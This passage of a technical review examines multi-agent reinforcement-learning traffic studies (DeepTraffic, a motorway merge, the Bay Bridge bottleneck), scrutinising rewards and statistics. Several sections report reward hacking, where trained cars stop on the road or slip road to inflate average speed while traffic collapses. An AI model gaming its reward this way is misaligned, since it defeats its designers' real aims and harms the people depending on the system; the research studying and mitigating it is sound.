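| After six generations | 62.63 | 65.66 | 67.93 |

The winning settings specified seven layers and 21 neurons. The network's input covered three lanes on either side of the car, 30 cells ahead and 13 behind, for a total of 301 cells.

This network was mediocre by the competition's standards. The basic network in the game's public repository, MIT Deep Learning's *DeepTraffic*, reaches about 66.8 mph, and Fridman and colleagues report that the best competitors had reached 76 mph. The scoring conditions may have differed, but a network about 8 mph slower than the best probably still had a lot to learn about ordinary overtaking. Fridman and colleagues also found that giving later rewards more weight nearly always improved the score, since a car often has to plan many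 moves ahead to avoid a cluster of traffic. The search still ended with a discount factor of only 0.9, which makes patient driving harder to learn, whether it helps the car itself or its neighbours.

### Copied and joint training

For the copied policy, Schutera and colleagues trained the network with one controlled car among 19 random ones. DeepTraffic could not copy the trained network into other cars, so they added that feature. For joint training, they used the game's built-in option to control several cars at once, with the controlled cars' average speed as the reward. MIT Deep Learning describes the challenge as designing an algorithm that doesn't get in its own way.

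In *reward function in mit deep traffic challenge*, a 2018 question-and-answer thread started by a user called mrk, another user quotes the line of the game's code that computes the reward:

$$r = \frac{\bar v - 60}{20}$$

Here $\bar v$ is an average speed in mph. At 66 mph the reward is 0.3, and each further 1 mph adds 0.05. If $\bar v$ is the average over eleven cars, a car that gains 1 mph without affecting the others adds less than 0.005 to the reward. Any team reward dilutes each car's contribution in this way.

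It is less clear what the ten extra cars contribute to training. Fridman and colleagues describe each as running a "clone of a competitor's code", which explains how the cars drive but not whether the network learns from their experience. MIT Deep Learning's documentation doesn't explain this either. It states that each car runs a copy and chooses greedily, and that the graph on the game page tracks only the centre car's reward.

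The extra cars could contribute in two ways. All eleven cars might add their transitions to the replay memory, which would give the network eleven times as much experience per step. Or only the centre car might learn, while the other ten drive with copies of its weights. The centre car could then still learn to drive among cars that behave as it does, but it would have no more data than a car trained alone.

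The design of ConvNetJS, the software library that runs the game's networks, is weak evidence for the second reading. Its basic training loop serves one learner. The program passes in one observation, carries out the action the library returns, and then passes in one reward. MIT's programmers could still have run that loop for every car. Even simpler details were unclear to outsiders. In *Compatible to OpenAI Gym?*, a GitHub discussion among the game's users and developers, a programmer rebuilding the simulator in Python had to ask how the game orders the network's inputs, when a cell counts as occupied and how the game computes speed.

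If all eleven cars supplied experience, joint training could do better than copying one car's network simply because it had more varied data. If only the centre car did, any advantage would have to come from the traffic it trained in or from the reward.

### Speeds with one to eleven cars

Schutera and colleagues tested both methods with every number of controlled cars from one to eleven, running five evaluations each time. With one car, the two methods are the same. When they added the first few controlled cars, the average speed fell under both methods, then recovered. A line fitted to the average speeds over the whole range rose by 0.342 mph per added car for the copied policy and 0.379 mph for joint training.

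They attribute the initial fall to the settings, which they had tuned for a single car driving among random ones. Competition for gaps may also contribute. If two cars running copies of the same network observe an opening in the same lane, both will tend to head for it, and the safety system holds back whichever arrives second.

Joint training's advantage is 0.037 mph per added car, or 0.37 mph over ten added cars. This is smaller than the largest gap between the best and worst of five evaluations of the same fleet, which was 0.5 mph. Fridman and colleagues found that a score becomes stable, with a standard deviation below 0.1 mph, only after about 100 runs of 10,000 steps each.

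Comparing 0.37 with 0.5 is a little harsh on joint training, though, because each fitted line draws on 55 evaluations. A range of 0.5 mph among five scores suggests a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.21 mph, if the scores follow a bell curve. With five evaluations at each fleet size $n$ from 1 to 11, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is then

$$\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{5\sum_{n=1}^{11}(n-6)^2}} = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{0.21}{\sqrt{550}} \approx 0.013 \text{ mph per car.}$$

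The observed difference is nearly three times this, so noise in the evaluations alone would rarely produce it.

Luck in training is the bigger problem. Two networks trained with identical settings usually end up different, because they start from different random weights and meet different traffic. Schutera and colleagues repeated the evaluations but do not report repeating the training, and the whole line for the copied policy comes from a single trained network. Suppose they trained a separate joint network for each fleet size, and retraining such a network would shift its score by about a third of a mile per hour. Chance would then typically produce a difference in slope about as large as the one they found. Such a shift would be unremarkable in a game where the five final combinations of settings differed by more than 5 mph.

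The slope also doesn't show which method is faster. Speeds that fall and then recover don't lie on a straight line, and a deeper fall with the first few cars makes the fitted line steeper even if the largest fleets are no faster. The steeper line for joint training could therefore partly reflect lower speeds with just a few controlled cars. Schutera and colleagues conclude that the two methods reached "approximately the same level of performance", though they give joint training the edge as the number of controlled cars grows.

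### Faster cars in place of slower ones

Controlling more cars raised speeds much more than switching from copying to joint training did. Going from one controlled car to eleven raised the fitted speed by 3.4 mph for the copied policy and 3.8 mph for joint training. The traffic itself also changed, so this gain may not be entirely due to cars learning to make way for each other.

The road always holds 20 cars, so each added controlled car replaces a random one. A car set to 80 mph that looks for open road takes the place of one set to 65 mph that changes lanes without purpose. With $n$ controlled cars, the average set speed on the road is

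$$\frac{80n + 65(20-n)}{20} = 65 + 0.75n \text{ mph.}$$

Each replacement therefore raises the average set speed by 0.75 mph, about twice the gain per car that Schutera and colleagues measured. The number of slow obstacles falls from 19 to 9. Controlled cars could easily go 3 or 4 mph faster in such traffic without giving way to one another.

A simple control would have separated the two effects, but Schutera and colleagues report none. They could have put one trained car among ten cars set to 80 mph that either still acted at random or followed a basic overtaking rule. If the trained car sped up as much among these as among copies of itself, the gain would come from removing slow traffic.

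The score also leaves out the speed of the cars that aren't controlled. Controlled cars can raise their own average speed by cutting into gaps and slowing the cars behind, so that average is not a good measure of traffic flow. The average speed of all 20 cars would be a reasonable one, because the number of cars on the road is fixed. If joint training does make eleven controlled cars 0.37 mph faster than the copied policy does, the nine random cars, which in a real city would belong to people who hadn't bought a self-driving car, would need to lose only 0.45 mph each to cancel the gain.

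### Counting hold-ups

Schutera and colleagues also examined how the cars got stuck. They described each congestion incident with four values:

$$\mathbf{cp} = \{B, S, D, C\}$$

$B$ is 1 if the car is fully blocked and 0 if it can still pass on the left, on the right or straight ahead. $S$ is the speed at which it drove into the congestion, and $D$ is the speed it lost in the next half second of simulated time. $C$ shows whether another controlled car helped hold it up. For example, a car that comes up at 72 mph behind a controlled car doing 66 mph, with the left lane free, would have $B = 0$, $S = 72$, $D = 6$ and $C = 1$.

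The number of incidents rose with the number of controlled cars, but so did average speed. The number of full enclosures ($B = 1$) stayed at around 50. Most of the additional incidents were mild, slowing the car by 1 to 11 mph. Schutera and colleagues conclude that controlled cars soon regain their speed because they anticipate congestion and either leave a bad position early or break up a formation that would have led to a jam.

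The mildness may have a more mechanical cause. A car doing 80 mph that comes up four cells behind one doing 65 mph loses 15 mph when the safety system slows it to match. Behind another controlled car doing 74 mph, it loses only 6 mph. Replacing slow cars with fast ones therefore makes some of these losses smaller, however well the cars anticipate. Fast cars also travel at similar speeds, so they stay in view of each other for longer and have more chances to hold each other up.

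The breakdown of incidents by lost speed compares one car with eleven only under the copied policy, which was trained with only one controlled car on the road. So even if the mild incidents do reflect skilful driving, joint training wasn't needed to produce it.

Schutera and colleagues use $C$ to assess how much the cars cooperate, but it counts interference. A car that slows down early and lets a neighbour in may prevent an incident, in which case $C$ records nothing. Comparing the share of incidents with $C = 1$ to chance could still be informative. In a fleet of eleven, ten of the other 19 cars are controlled, so an obstructing car picked at random would be a controlled one 53 per cent of the time. A share well below that would suggest that controlled cars keep out of each other's way. Schutera and colleagues plot these incidents for both methods but don't make this comparison.

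### Joint training with one car's settings

The comparison may also understate what joint training can do. Schutera and colleagues applied the settings they had found for a single car to both methods, and they suggest that joint training would benefit from its own settings. For example, the replay memory held 5,000 transitions. If all eleven cars stored theirs, it would cover only about 455 decisions per car. The experience would be recent, but much of it would show the same traffic from different cars' positions.

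The rate of exploration matters more. The search selected a minimum of 0.86, so a car in training took at least 86 per cent of its actions at random. This does little harm when a single car is training, because Q-learning can learn the value of good actions from mostly random experience. In joint training, the random actions also change the traffic that the other cars learn from. If all the cars explored at this rate, then on average eight or nine of the ten other cars in a car's fleet were acting at random at any decision, much like the untrained cars around them.

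Under those conditions the jointly trained network would have had little opportunity to learn how its copies behave when they drive greedily, because it would mostly have learned to drive among faster random cars. Two training methods that exposed the network to such similar behaviour would probably produce similar drivers, so a near tie between them wouldn't show that joint training has little to offer. The search also chose a separate exploration rate of 22 per cent for test time. If the extra cars used that rate during training, their behaviour would have been much closer to the network's own later behaviour.

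Schutera and colleagues nevertheless expect joint training to become "inevitable" as more cars on the road drive themselves. Their results support this prediction only weakly, since the difference between the slopes, 0.037 mph per added car, would come to 0.7 mph if the network controlled all 20 cars on the road. They recommend testing larger shares of controlled cars, training for longer and searching more widely for settings. A 2026 comparison of single-car training with self-play, discussed later, also addresses this question.

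## A motorway merge: what the cars are rewarded for

DeepTraffic always has 20 cars on the road, but at a motorway merge cars enter and leave, so their average speed can rise simply because fewer of them are on the road. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network trained to raise average speed will exploit this. It then compares nine rewards for cars that share one policy. The worst brought traffic almost to a standstill, and the best let through 15 per cent more cars than human-like driving did.

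### The road

The simulated main road has a single lane 700 m long, and a slip road joins it after 600 m. Each hour, 2,000 cars try to enter on the main road and 200 on the slip road. The network controls every tenth car on the main road. All the others follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Neither road has priority, and if two cars reach the junction together, the slower one gives way. Each run lasts 1,000 seconds and is simulated in half-second steps.

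Without controlled cars, the merging traffic causes stop-and-go waves, and the average speed is 7.27 m/s, or 26 km/h. The queue often reaches back to the entrance, so each hour only 1,725 of the 2,200 cars get onto the road, and 1,558 leave it.

### Keeping other cars out

Cui and colleagues began with central control, in which one network drives up to five cars at once. The network receives each car's speed, the speeds of the cars directly ahead and behind, and the gaps to them. They trained it with three rewards. The first, taken from Flow, a widely used software package for such experiments, measures how close all the cars are to a desired speed, with a penalty for short gaps. The other two are the average speed and the number of cars leaving at each step.

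| Reward | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human-like traffic) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.27 |
| Flow's reward | 1,769 | 1,725 | 18.95 |
| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.34 |
| Outflow | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.21 |

Rewarding average speed produced the fastest traffic and the lowest outflow, well below that of human-like driving. The average covers only cars already on the road, so a controlled car can raise it by slowing down just after entering. This holds back the cars waiting to enter, whose delay doesn't count, and leaves open road for the cars ahead. Dividing outflow by speed gives a rough traffic density of 20 cars per kilometre, compared with 31 under the outflow reward and 60 in human-like traffic.

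Outflow is harder to game in this way, because a car that can't enter can't leave either. But it doesn't distinguish between the two roads. Only one car in eleven comes from the slip road, so a controller might raise outflow by holding those cars back while the main road runs freely. Cui and colleagues mention limiting the longest delay as another aim, but they don't report outflow separately for each road. Some later rewards for mixed traffic at junctions account for waiting. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines throughput with terms for collisions and waiting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) adds a fairness term and reports that it cut the worst starvation, where one stream of traffic waits while others flow, by 60 to 86 per cent.

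### A reward for each car

In the decentralised version, the controlled cars share one PPO-trained policy, which sets each car's acceleration. Each car's observation is

$$o_i = \left[\frac{v_i}{V},\ \frac{v_i^L}{V},\ \frac{h_i^L}{H},\ \frac{v_i^F}{V},\ \frac{h_i^F}{H},\ \frac{d_i}{D},\ \frac{v^M}{V},\ \frac{d^M}{D}\right].$$

The first five numbers are the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it, and the speed of the car behind and the gap to it. The sixth is the distance to the junction, and the last two are the speed of the next merging car and its distance from the junction. The constants $V$, $H$ and $D$ are the maximum speed, gap and distance. The best results also relied on a ninth input, the average speed of the traffic between the car and the junction.

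Outflow is an awkward reward for these cars. A central controller is present for the whole run and collects a reward for every departure. A single car stops collecting rewards when it leaves, and by then most of its effect on the cars behind has yet to reach the exit. Cui and colleagues therefore used a different reward:

$$r_{i,t} = \begin{cases} -\eta_1 + \eta_2\,\dfrac{\bar v_t}{V} & \text{while car } i \text{ is on the road,}\\[2mm] B & \text{when it leaves.}\end{cases}$$

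The term $-\eta_1$ penalizes each car individually for every step it takes, $\bar v_t$ is the average speed of all the cars on the road, and $B$ is an exit bonus. The weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ add up to 1, so $\eta_2$ is the collective share of the reward.

| Collective share | Exit bonus | Outflow (cars per hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1,750 | 16.0 |
| 0% | 20 | 1,772 | 15.9 |
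| 10% | none | 1,622 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 20 | 1,791 | 15.9 |
| 20% | 20 | 1,797 | 16.0 |
| 30% | 20 | 1,741 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,750 | 15.6 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,745 | 13.1 |
| 100% | none | 271 | 1.5 |

### Why the purely collective reward failed

With a fully collective reward and no bonus, a controlled car stopped on the main road and let the merging cars pass at full speed. It collected reward from their speed for as long as it stayed there. The outflow was 271 cars per hour, little more than the 200 per hour that arrived on the slip road.

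A rough calculation shows why stopping can pay. At 16 m/s, a car covers the 700 m in about 88 steps. If the average speed is half the maximum, the car collects 0.5 per step, and with the discount factor of 0.998 used in training, its return is

$$0.5 \times \frac{1-0.998^{88}}{1-0.998} \approx 40.$$

If the car instead stops for the whole 2,000 steps and the average speed drops to a tenth of the maximum, the return is

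$$0.1 \times \frac{1-0.998^{2000}}{1-0.998} \approx 49.$$

The car does better by blocking the road, even though it has cut the average speed by 80 per cent.

Even by this arithmetic, the final jam was bad, because a car that stays for the whole run at an average of 1.54 m/s collects about 40 per cent less reward than one that drives through in traffic moving at 16 m/s. Cui and colleagues describe the jam as a local optimum, a poor solution that no small change improves. All the cars on the road receive the same reward at each step, but their returns differ because each car collects only until it leaves. A blocking car that drives off therefore gives up its remaining reward, while the benefit of the open road goes mostly to cars that enter later.

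The exit bonus raised outflow from 271 to 1,745, although it is a surprisingly small incentive. A car that stays from early in the run until the end earns nearly 500 times the average speed, measured as a fraction of the maximum. The bonus of 20 exceeds that only when the average speed is below about 4 per cent of the maximum, so it may work mainly by giving cars a reason to leave a bad jam. The cars still had reason to linger, and traffic moved at 13.1 m/s, slower than with any other reward that included the bonus. The bottleneck experiments in the next section remove the exit problem by sending departing cars back to the start.

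### Why the individual reward worked

Cars penalised only for their own time on the road raised outflow to 1,750, achieving 80 per cent of the best mixture's improvement over human-like traffic. A car on a single-lane road can't overtake, so it saves time mainly by avoiding stops, and each stop it avoids also spares the cars behind it. Slowing early for a merging car can therefore be worthwhile even for a car penalised only for its own time.

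Since the slower car gives way at the junction, a controlled car could also save time by arriving fast and making the merging car wait. That too would raise total outflow, because the main road carries ten times as much traffic. Cui and colleagues don't report which of these the individually rewarded cars did.

The controlled cars also had little need to cooperate with each other. These speeds imply that about 22 cars are on the road at once, and only about two of those are controlled, separated by nine human-like drivers. The experiment therefore mostly tests how a controlled car should treat cars that don't run its network.

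Cars evidently don't need a fully shared objective to cooperate in this way. But the collapse to 271 doesn't mean that shared objectives are harmful, because the central controller also had a shared objective, outflow, and achieved 1,804. The cars failed when their shared reward was average speed and nothing encouraged them to leave.

It is less clear whether a little collective reward improves on a purely individual one. With the bonus, a 20 per cent collective share gave 25 more cars per hour than no collective share. Cui and colleagues trained each version three times, kept the network with the highest return and ran it in 100 simulations. Their margins of error, about 7 cars per hour, cover variation between those simulations but not between training runs, which they say was high.

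The version with a 10 per cent share and no bonus suggests how much chance in training could affect outflow. Its outflow was 1,622, 128 below that of the purely individual reward without a bonus, although the two rewards are almost the same. With a 10 per cent share, a car loses between 0.8 and 0.9 per step, so it still has a strong incentive to leave. If chance explains even a fifth of the 128 gap, it could also account for the advantage of the 20 per cent mixture.

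Designers still mix the two kinds of reward. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) trains merging cars with a reward that adds a global term for safety and traffic flow to individual terms for keeping to a desired speed. Rewarding a car for its neighbours' progress, as in the intersection experiments discussed later, is a compromise between the two.

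### What the cars need to sense

Cui and colleagues also varied what the cars could observe, using the 10 per cent collective share with the bonus. Cars that observed only their own speed and the vehicles directly ahead and behind reached 1,611, barely better than human-like traffic.

| Additional inputs | Outflow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,611 |
| Merging car | 1,601 |
| Distance to junction | 1,663 |
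| Distance and merging car | 1,675 |
| Merging car and speed of traffic ahead | 1,667 |
| Distance and speed of traffic ahead | 1,686 |
| All three | 1,791 |

No two of the additional inputs worked nearly as well as all three together. A car may need all three to time its arrival: how far away the junction is, whether another car is coming, and whether there is a queue in between. However, each figure again comes from the best of three training runs.

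The ninth input, the average speed of all the traffic ahead, weakens the claim that these cars rely on their own sensors. A car 500 m from the junction can't measure it with radar and cameras, because other vehicles block the view. Without that input, the best result was 1,675, an improvement of 7 per cent over human-like traffic, compared with 15 per cent for the full set of inputs. The input also made training less stable. Cui and colleagues suspect this was because its value depends so heavily on how well the current policy drives.

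Even the merging car may be out of sight. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (Zhang, Macke and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, suggests that roadside infrastructure might have to supply the merging car's position and speed. *Z-Merge* (2025) takes this approach to merging in mixed traffic, with a roadside unit that sends the cars information about each zone of the road.

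### Longer roads and other traffic

Cui and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on the small merge would work on a larger one. They modelled part of Interstate 696 in Michigan, reduced to a single lane, with 3.1 km of road before the junction and 5.1 km after it. They drew a window around the junction, about the size of the small merge. The centrally trained network controlled the automated cars inside the window without further training, and outside it those cars drove like the human models. Outflow was 1,017 cars per hour, compared with 937 for human-like traffic. This test used central control and did not involve the shared policy.

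A network trained from scratch inside the window did about as well, at 1,013, so the main benefit of the transfer was saving up to 80 per cent of the training time. Training on the whole road with up to 30 controlled cars failed badly. With the outflow reward, only 367 cars per hour left and 562 entered. Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to the large number of possible states and actions, a noisy reward and the long delay before an action affects it.

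The delay between a car entering and leaving could by itself explain much of the poor result. Central training used a discount factor of 0.99. On the small merge, a car leaves about 88 steps after it enters, so its departure counts for 41 per cent of its full value at the time of entry. On the long road, the trip takes about 1,000 steps and the departure counts for only 0.004 per cent. Although the reward was outflow, the network therefore had almost no incentive to let cars onto the long road.

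Zhang and colleagues used the shared policy and the mixed reward to test whether one network could cope with different traffic. They trained 30 networks, each with a different combination of inflow, penetration rate and spacing of the controlled cars. The most robust network was trained in heavy traffic, where it controlled 30 per cent of the main-road cars, chosen at random. On the single-lane merge, it improved on human-like traffic at penetration rates as low as 1 per cent. With two slip roads, its advantage was smaller when the roads were closer together, but some remained at 200 m.

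They also added a second lane to the main road, which human-like drivers could use to pass the queue. With controlled cars making up 10 to 40 per cent of the right-hand lane, outflow rose by about 4 per cent and speed roughly doubled. The controlled cars slowed when traffic ahead was congested, which reduced the traffic reaching the junction, and they opened gaps that other cars could move into. These results make the single lane less of a concern, although the drivers were still simulated. Neither group trained a network with one controlled car and copied it into the others, so the merge experiments don't show how much joint training adds.

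### When average speed replaces travel time

Rewarding average speed has since become a standard example of reward hacking, in which a network scores well on its reward but does badly at what its designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a related merge in which the true aim is to keep everyone's total travel time low. On that measure, human-like driving scored −2,280 and a network trained directly on it scored −930. A network trained on average speed scored −57,380, because its cars blocked the slip road and left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

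*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true aim. In its motorway merging task, cars controlled by small networks joined the motorway, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road, which kept the average speed high.

Average speed seems a sensible reward because, in ordinary human traffic, faster roads do mean shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this as a correlation $r$ between the substitute reward $\tilde R$ and the true one under human-like driving. The correlation breaks down in situations that human drivers rarely create, such as a car parked at the end of a slip road. Their remedy is to penalise the network for creating them, by maximising

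$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2\big(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}\big)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $J$ is the return, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ describe how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the trained policy and under human-like driving. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far apart they are, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the spread of the substitute reward in human-like traffic. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens. At the best penalty strength, the score was −1.15, about half the loss of human-like traffic. However, the penalty also discourages good actions that people rarely take, and its strength can be chosen by the true score only if that score is known.

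In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the least favourable reward that still has the assumed correlation with the substitute reward. Their policies had better worst-case scores than that earlier method's in every environment they tested.

Another approach is to correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from average speed, compares runs of the trained policy with human-like driving, and learns a correction from judgements about which run is better. The repaired reward produced better traffic than human-like driving. But the merge was the only one of the four environments tested where the method did not beat all the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch, by a statistically significant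 margin. The judgements came from the true reward plus simulated noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether people watching traffic could supply them.

Asking a language model to write the reward takes less work but is less reliable. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried this with Gemini 3 in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, on tasks that included controlling autonomous vehicles on a highway. Even with a very detailed description of the aim, the model often wrote a reward that ranked runs differently from the true reward. They got better rewards by having the model propose measurable features, then learning each feature's weight from comparisons between imagined outcomes.

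## A lane-reduction bottleneck: cars that learn to hold traffic back

At the motorway merge, cars that slowed down near the entrance raised the average speed but let fewer vehicles through. Where a road loses lanes, however, holding traffic back at the right moment can let more through. Vinitsky and colleagues trained cars to do this on a simplified model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The cars shared one network and were rewarded as a team for outflow. On an overloaded road, outflow rose by about 17 per cent when the network controlled one car in twenty, and by about 31 per cent when it controlled two in five. However, the cars used vehicle counts from the road as well as their own sensors.

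### Why some cars have to wait

The real bridge narrows after its tollbooths from 15 lanes to eight and then to five. The model narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, and its cars cannot change lanes.

Vinitsky and colleagues first filled the model with simulated human drivers and raised the inflow from 400 to 3,500 cars per hour in steps of 100. Below 2,300 cars per hour, no jam formed. Above 2,500 a jam was almost certain, and the capacity drop described earlier cut outflow to about 1,550.

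A jam therefore reduces the road's flow by about 750 cars per hour, a third of what it can carry. If 3,500 cars arrive in an hour, more get through when some wait outside the bottleneck than when they all enter it without waiting. Even with perfect control, the queue would grow by 1,200 cars per hour, because more cars arrive than the road can carry. Without control, it grows by 1,950 cars per hour.

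### What the network controls

On the stretch just before the bottleneck, the network sets each controlled car's acceleration every 2.5 seconds. Everywhere else, the ordinary car-following model drives the car. Vinitsky and colleagues scaled the network's outputs so that an untrained network would often brake hard, which made the cars more likely to try stopping and waiting at the entrance. Between 20 and 200 controlled cars, depending on the penetration rate, share the network's weights, which are trained with TD3.

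At each step, every controlled car receives the reward

$$r_t = \frac{n_t}{50},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of vehicles that have just left the road. A training run lasts 1,000 seconds after a warm-up, so a total of 10 means 500 departures, or 1,800 per hour. Good policies scored around 10. Cars that drove straight in scored slightly above 8, and cars that mostly stood still scored below 2. Waiting at the right times thus gains less than 2 points, while waiting too much can lose more than 6.

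### Equal rewards, unequal time on the road

As at the merge, a controlled car stops collecting reward when it leaves. A car that stays longer is rewarded for more departures, including those of the cars it let go ahead. The cars' interests can therefore conflict even though they share a reward.

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this by changing the two-car game described earlier. A car that goes alone now receives nothing, because it has left the road before the reward arrives. The first number in each cell is car 1's reward.

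| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Car 1 holds back** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the other car goes with probability $p$, going is worth $p$ and holding back is worth $2p$, so holding back is better whenever the other car might go. As both cars learn this, $p$ falls to zero and nobody goes. This is an equilibrium because a car that goes alone still gets nothing, so neither car can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

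Both cars waiting is a weak equilibrium, because a car that goes alone does no worse. The best outcome, with one car going and the other waiting, is also a weak equilibrium, but exploration disrupts it. If the waiting car occasionally goes as well, the other car does better to wait.

Vinitsky and colleagues send departing cars back to the start of the road during training. All the controlled cars then collect reward until the run ends, so their returns are equal and no car can raise its own return by lowering the others'. The exit bonus at the merge addressed the same problem less completely. Vinitsky and colleagues decided against rewarding cars after they leave because cars that left early would collect a lot of reward for traffic they had barely influenced, which would make learning noisy.

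Rerouting sends cars back through the bottleneck during training, so they could learn strategies that only work on a loop. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore turn it off for testing. They don't report how cars trained without rerouting behave. The closest evidence is the jam that forms at the merge when the reward is purely collective.

Yan, König and Burgard (2024), in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, object that rerouting fixes the number of controlled cars, so traffic flow can't vary during training, and that cars could learn to predict when others will reappear. Their method treats the whole traffic system as a single learner during training. This learner still receives reward after individual cars leave, so the conflict doesn't arise. Each car still chooses its own actions from what it observes nearby.

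### More cars and more information

To time its entry well, a car needs to know roughly how full the bottleneck is. Vinitsky and colleagues compared three sets of inputs, all of which included the number of vehicles in the bottleneck. Overhead cameras or sensors in the road would have to supply that number.

The minimal set added the car's speed, position and time spent stopped, along with the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it. It also included the waiting time a hand-designed controller would choose, as a hint to speed up learning. The second set added average speeds on three stretches of the road. The third combined the count and the average speeds with radar readings of the nearest vehicles in every lane. The table gives outflow in cars per hour at an inflow of 3,500, where the outflow of uncontrolled traffic is about 1,550.

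| Penetration rate | Minimal | Minimal and average speeds | Radar, count and average speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,863 | 1,888 |
| 20% | 1,811 | 1,897 | 1,980 |
| 40% | 1,878 | 1,910 | 2,034 |

With 5 per cent of cars controlled, the extra information made no measurable difference, since the margins of error are 80 cars per hour or more. At 40 per cent, radar and average speeds together added about 150 cars per hour. One plausible reason is that a car can take turns with the next lane only if it observes that lane, and at 40 per cent the car waiting there is more likely to be controlled. The best result, 2,034 cars per hour, recovers nearly two-thirds of the capacity lost to the jam.

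Vinitsky and colleagues also tested ALINEA, an established way of controlling traffic lights at motorway entrances. It raises or lowers the permitted inflow $q$, within fixed limits, to keep the number of vehicles in the bottleneck near a target:

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + K\,(n_{\text{crit}} - \hat n).$$

Here $\hat n$ is the average count over the last 25 seconds, $n_{\text{crit}}$ is the target, and $K$ sets how strongly the lights react. Each green phase lasts four seconds and lets two cars through per lane. To admit 2,300 cars per hour from four lanes, the lights would need a 12.5-second cycle.

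Under the hand-designed controller, the automated cars use the same formula to decide how long to wait at the entrance. The learned policies beat this controller at every penetration rate, even though Vinitsky and colleagues had tried 75 combinations of settings for it. At 40 per cent penetration, the network that received radar, counts and average speeds matched the traffic lights.

Traffic lights have finer control than cars, because when a controlled car goes, the human drivers behind it follow, up to the next controlled car. On average, 19 human drivers follow each controlled car at a penetration rate of 5 per cent, but only 1.5 at 40 per cent.

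The figures in the table come from the best of 35 training runs for each setting. Picking the best run is a reasonable way to choose a controller, but it makes training look more reliable than it is. Most runs found a good policy at 10 per cent, but at 40 per cent rewards swung widely during training, probably because so many cars were changing their behaviour at once. Vinitsky and colleagues could not tell whether those policies were near the best possible.

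Yan, König and Burgard later got similar results on the same road layout, averaged over five training runs, so the gains don't depend on picking a lucky run. At an inflow of 2,500 cars per hour, about 1,560 got through without control, 1,890 with 5 per cent of cars controlled and 2,045 with 40 per cent. With ALINEA, 2,060 got through. The controlled cars sensed vehicles up to 100 m away. When they were trained with a range of 50 m, outflow at 40 per cent was only about 1,795. But giving every car a view of all the traffic, and letting the cars pool information, did not raise outflow at 40 per cent.

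### When the number of controlled cars changes

A policy trained in 10 per cent of the cars did much worse when Vinitsky and colleagues installed it in 40 per cent. They explain this with a simplified bottleneck that jams whenever more than 11 vehicles enter.

When 10 per cent of vehicles are controlled, each controlled car and its followers form a group of ten, so a second group must wait until the bottleneck is nearly clear. At 20 per cent, two groups of five can go together, and at 40 per cent, four groups averaging 2.5 vehicles can. A policy that learned at 10 per cent to release one group at a time will therefore leave most of the bottleneck empty at 40 per cent. A policy trained at 40 per cent would send in 40 vehicles if it released four groups at 10 per cent.

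A network trained with a single controlled car on a busy road and then copied to a larger fleet might be too cautious for the same reason, since that car would have had a long line of human drivers behind it during training. Vinitsky and colleagues never tried this, and always trained several controlled cars together.

To train one policy for all conditions, the researchers randomly chose a new penetration rate between 5 and 40 per cent for each training run. Using radar, counts and average speeds as inputs, the policy let through about 1,850 cars per hour at every rate they tested. It had somewhat lower outflow at 40 per cent as a result, but it did not need to be given the rate.

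With the minimal inputs and average speeds, the policy trained at random penetration rates let through about 100 fewer cars per hour at 5 per cent than a policy trained for that rate. At high rates, it let through about 250 more than the policies trained for those rates. A well-trained policy for a single rate should never do worse than one trained at random rates with the same inputs, so the policies for high rates were evidently far from the best possible. The policy trained at random rates achieved its results without a search over 35 runs. Varying the traffic may therefore have helped the network learn, as well as preparing it for different rates.

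### Managing without the count

These cars send each other no messages, but they all receive the same count from the road, so Vinitsky and colleagues also trained a network on radar inputs alone. Each car observed the speed and distance of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in every lane, and whether the network controlled that vehicle. It also had its own speed, lane and position, how long it had been stopped, and a clock.

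With radar alone, outflow was about 100 cars per hour lower than with the counts and average speeds, but still well above the outflow of uncontrolled traffic. The missing information may not explain the whole loss, because the radar-only network came from a single training run, while the network it was compared with was the best of 35. The paper is also inconsistent about whether training used a penetration rate of 5 or 10 per cent. However, the simulated radar was better than a real one, since it could detect vehicles at any distance and through other vehicles.

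Vinitsky and colleagues give three possible explanations for how the cars managed, and could not establish any of them.

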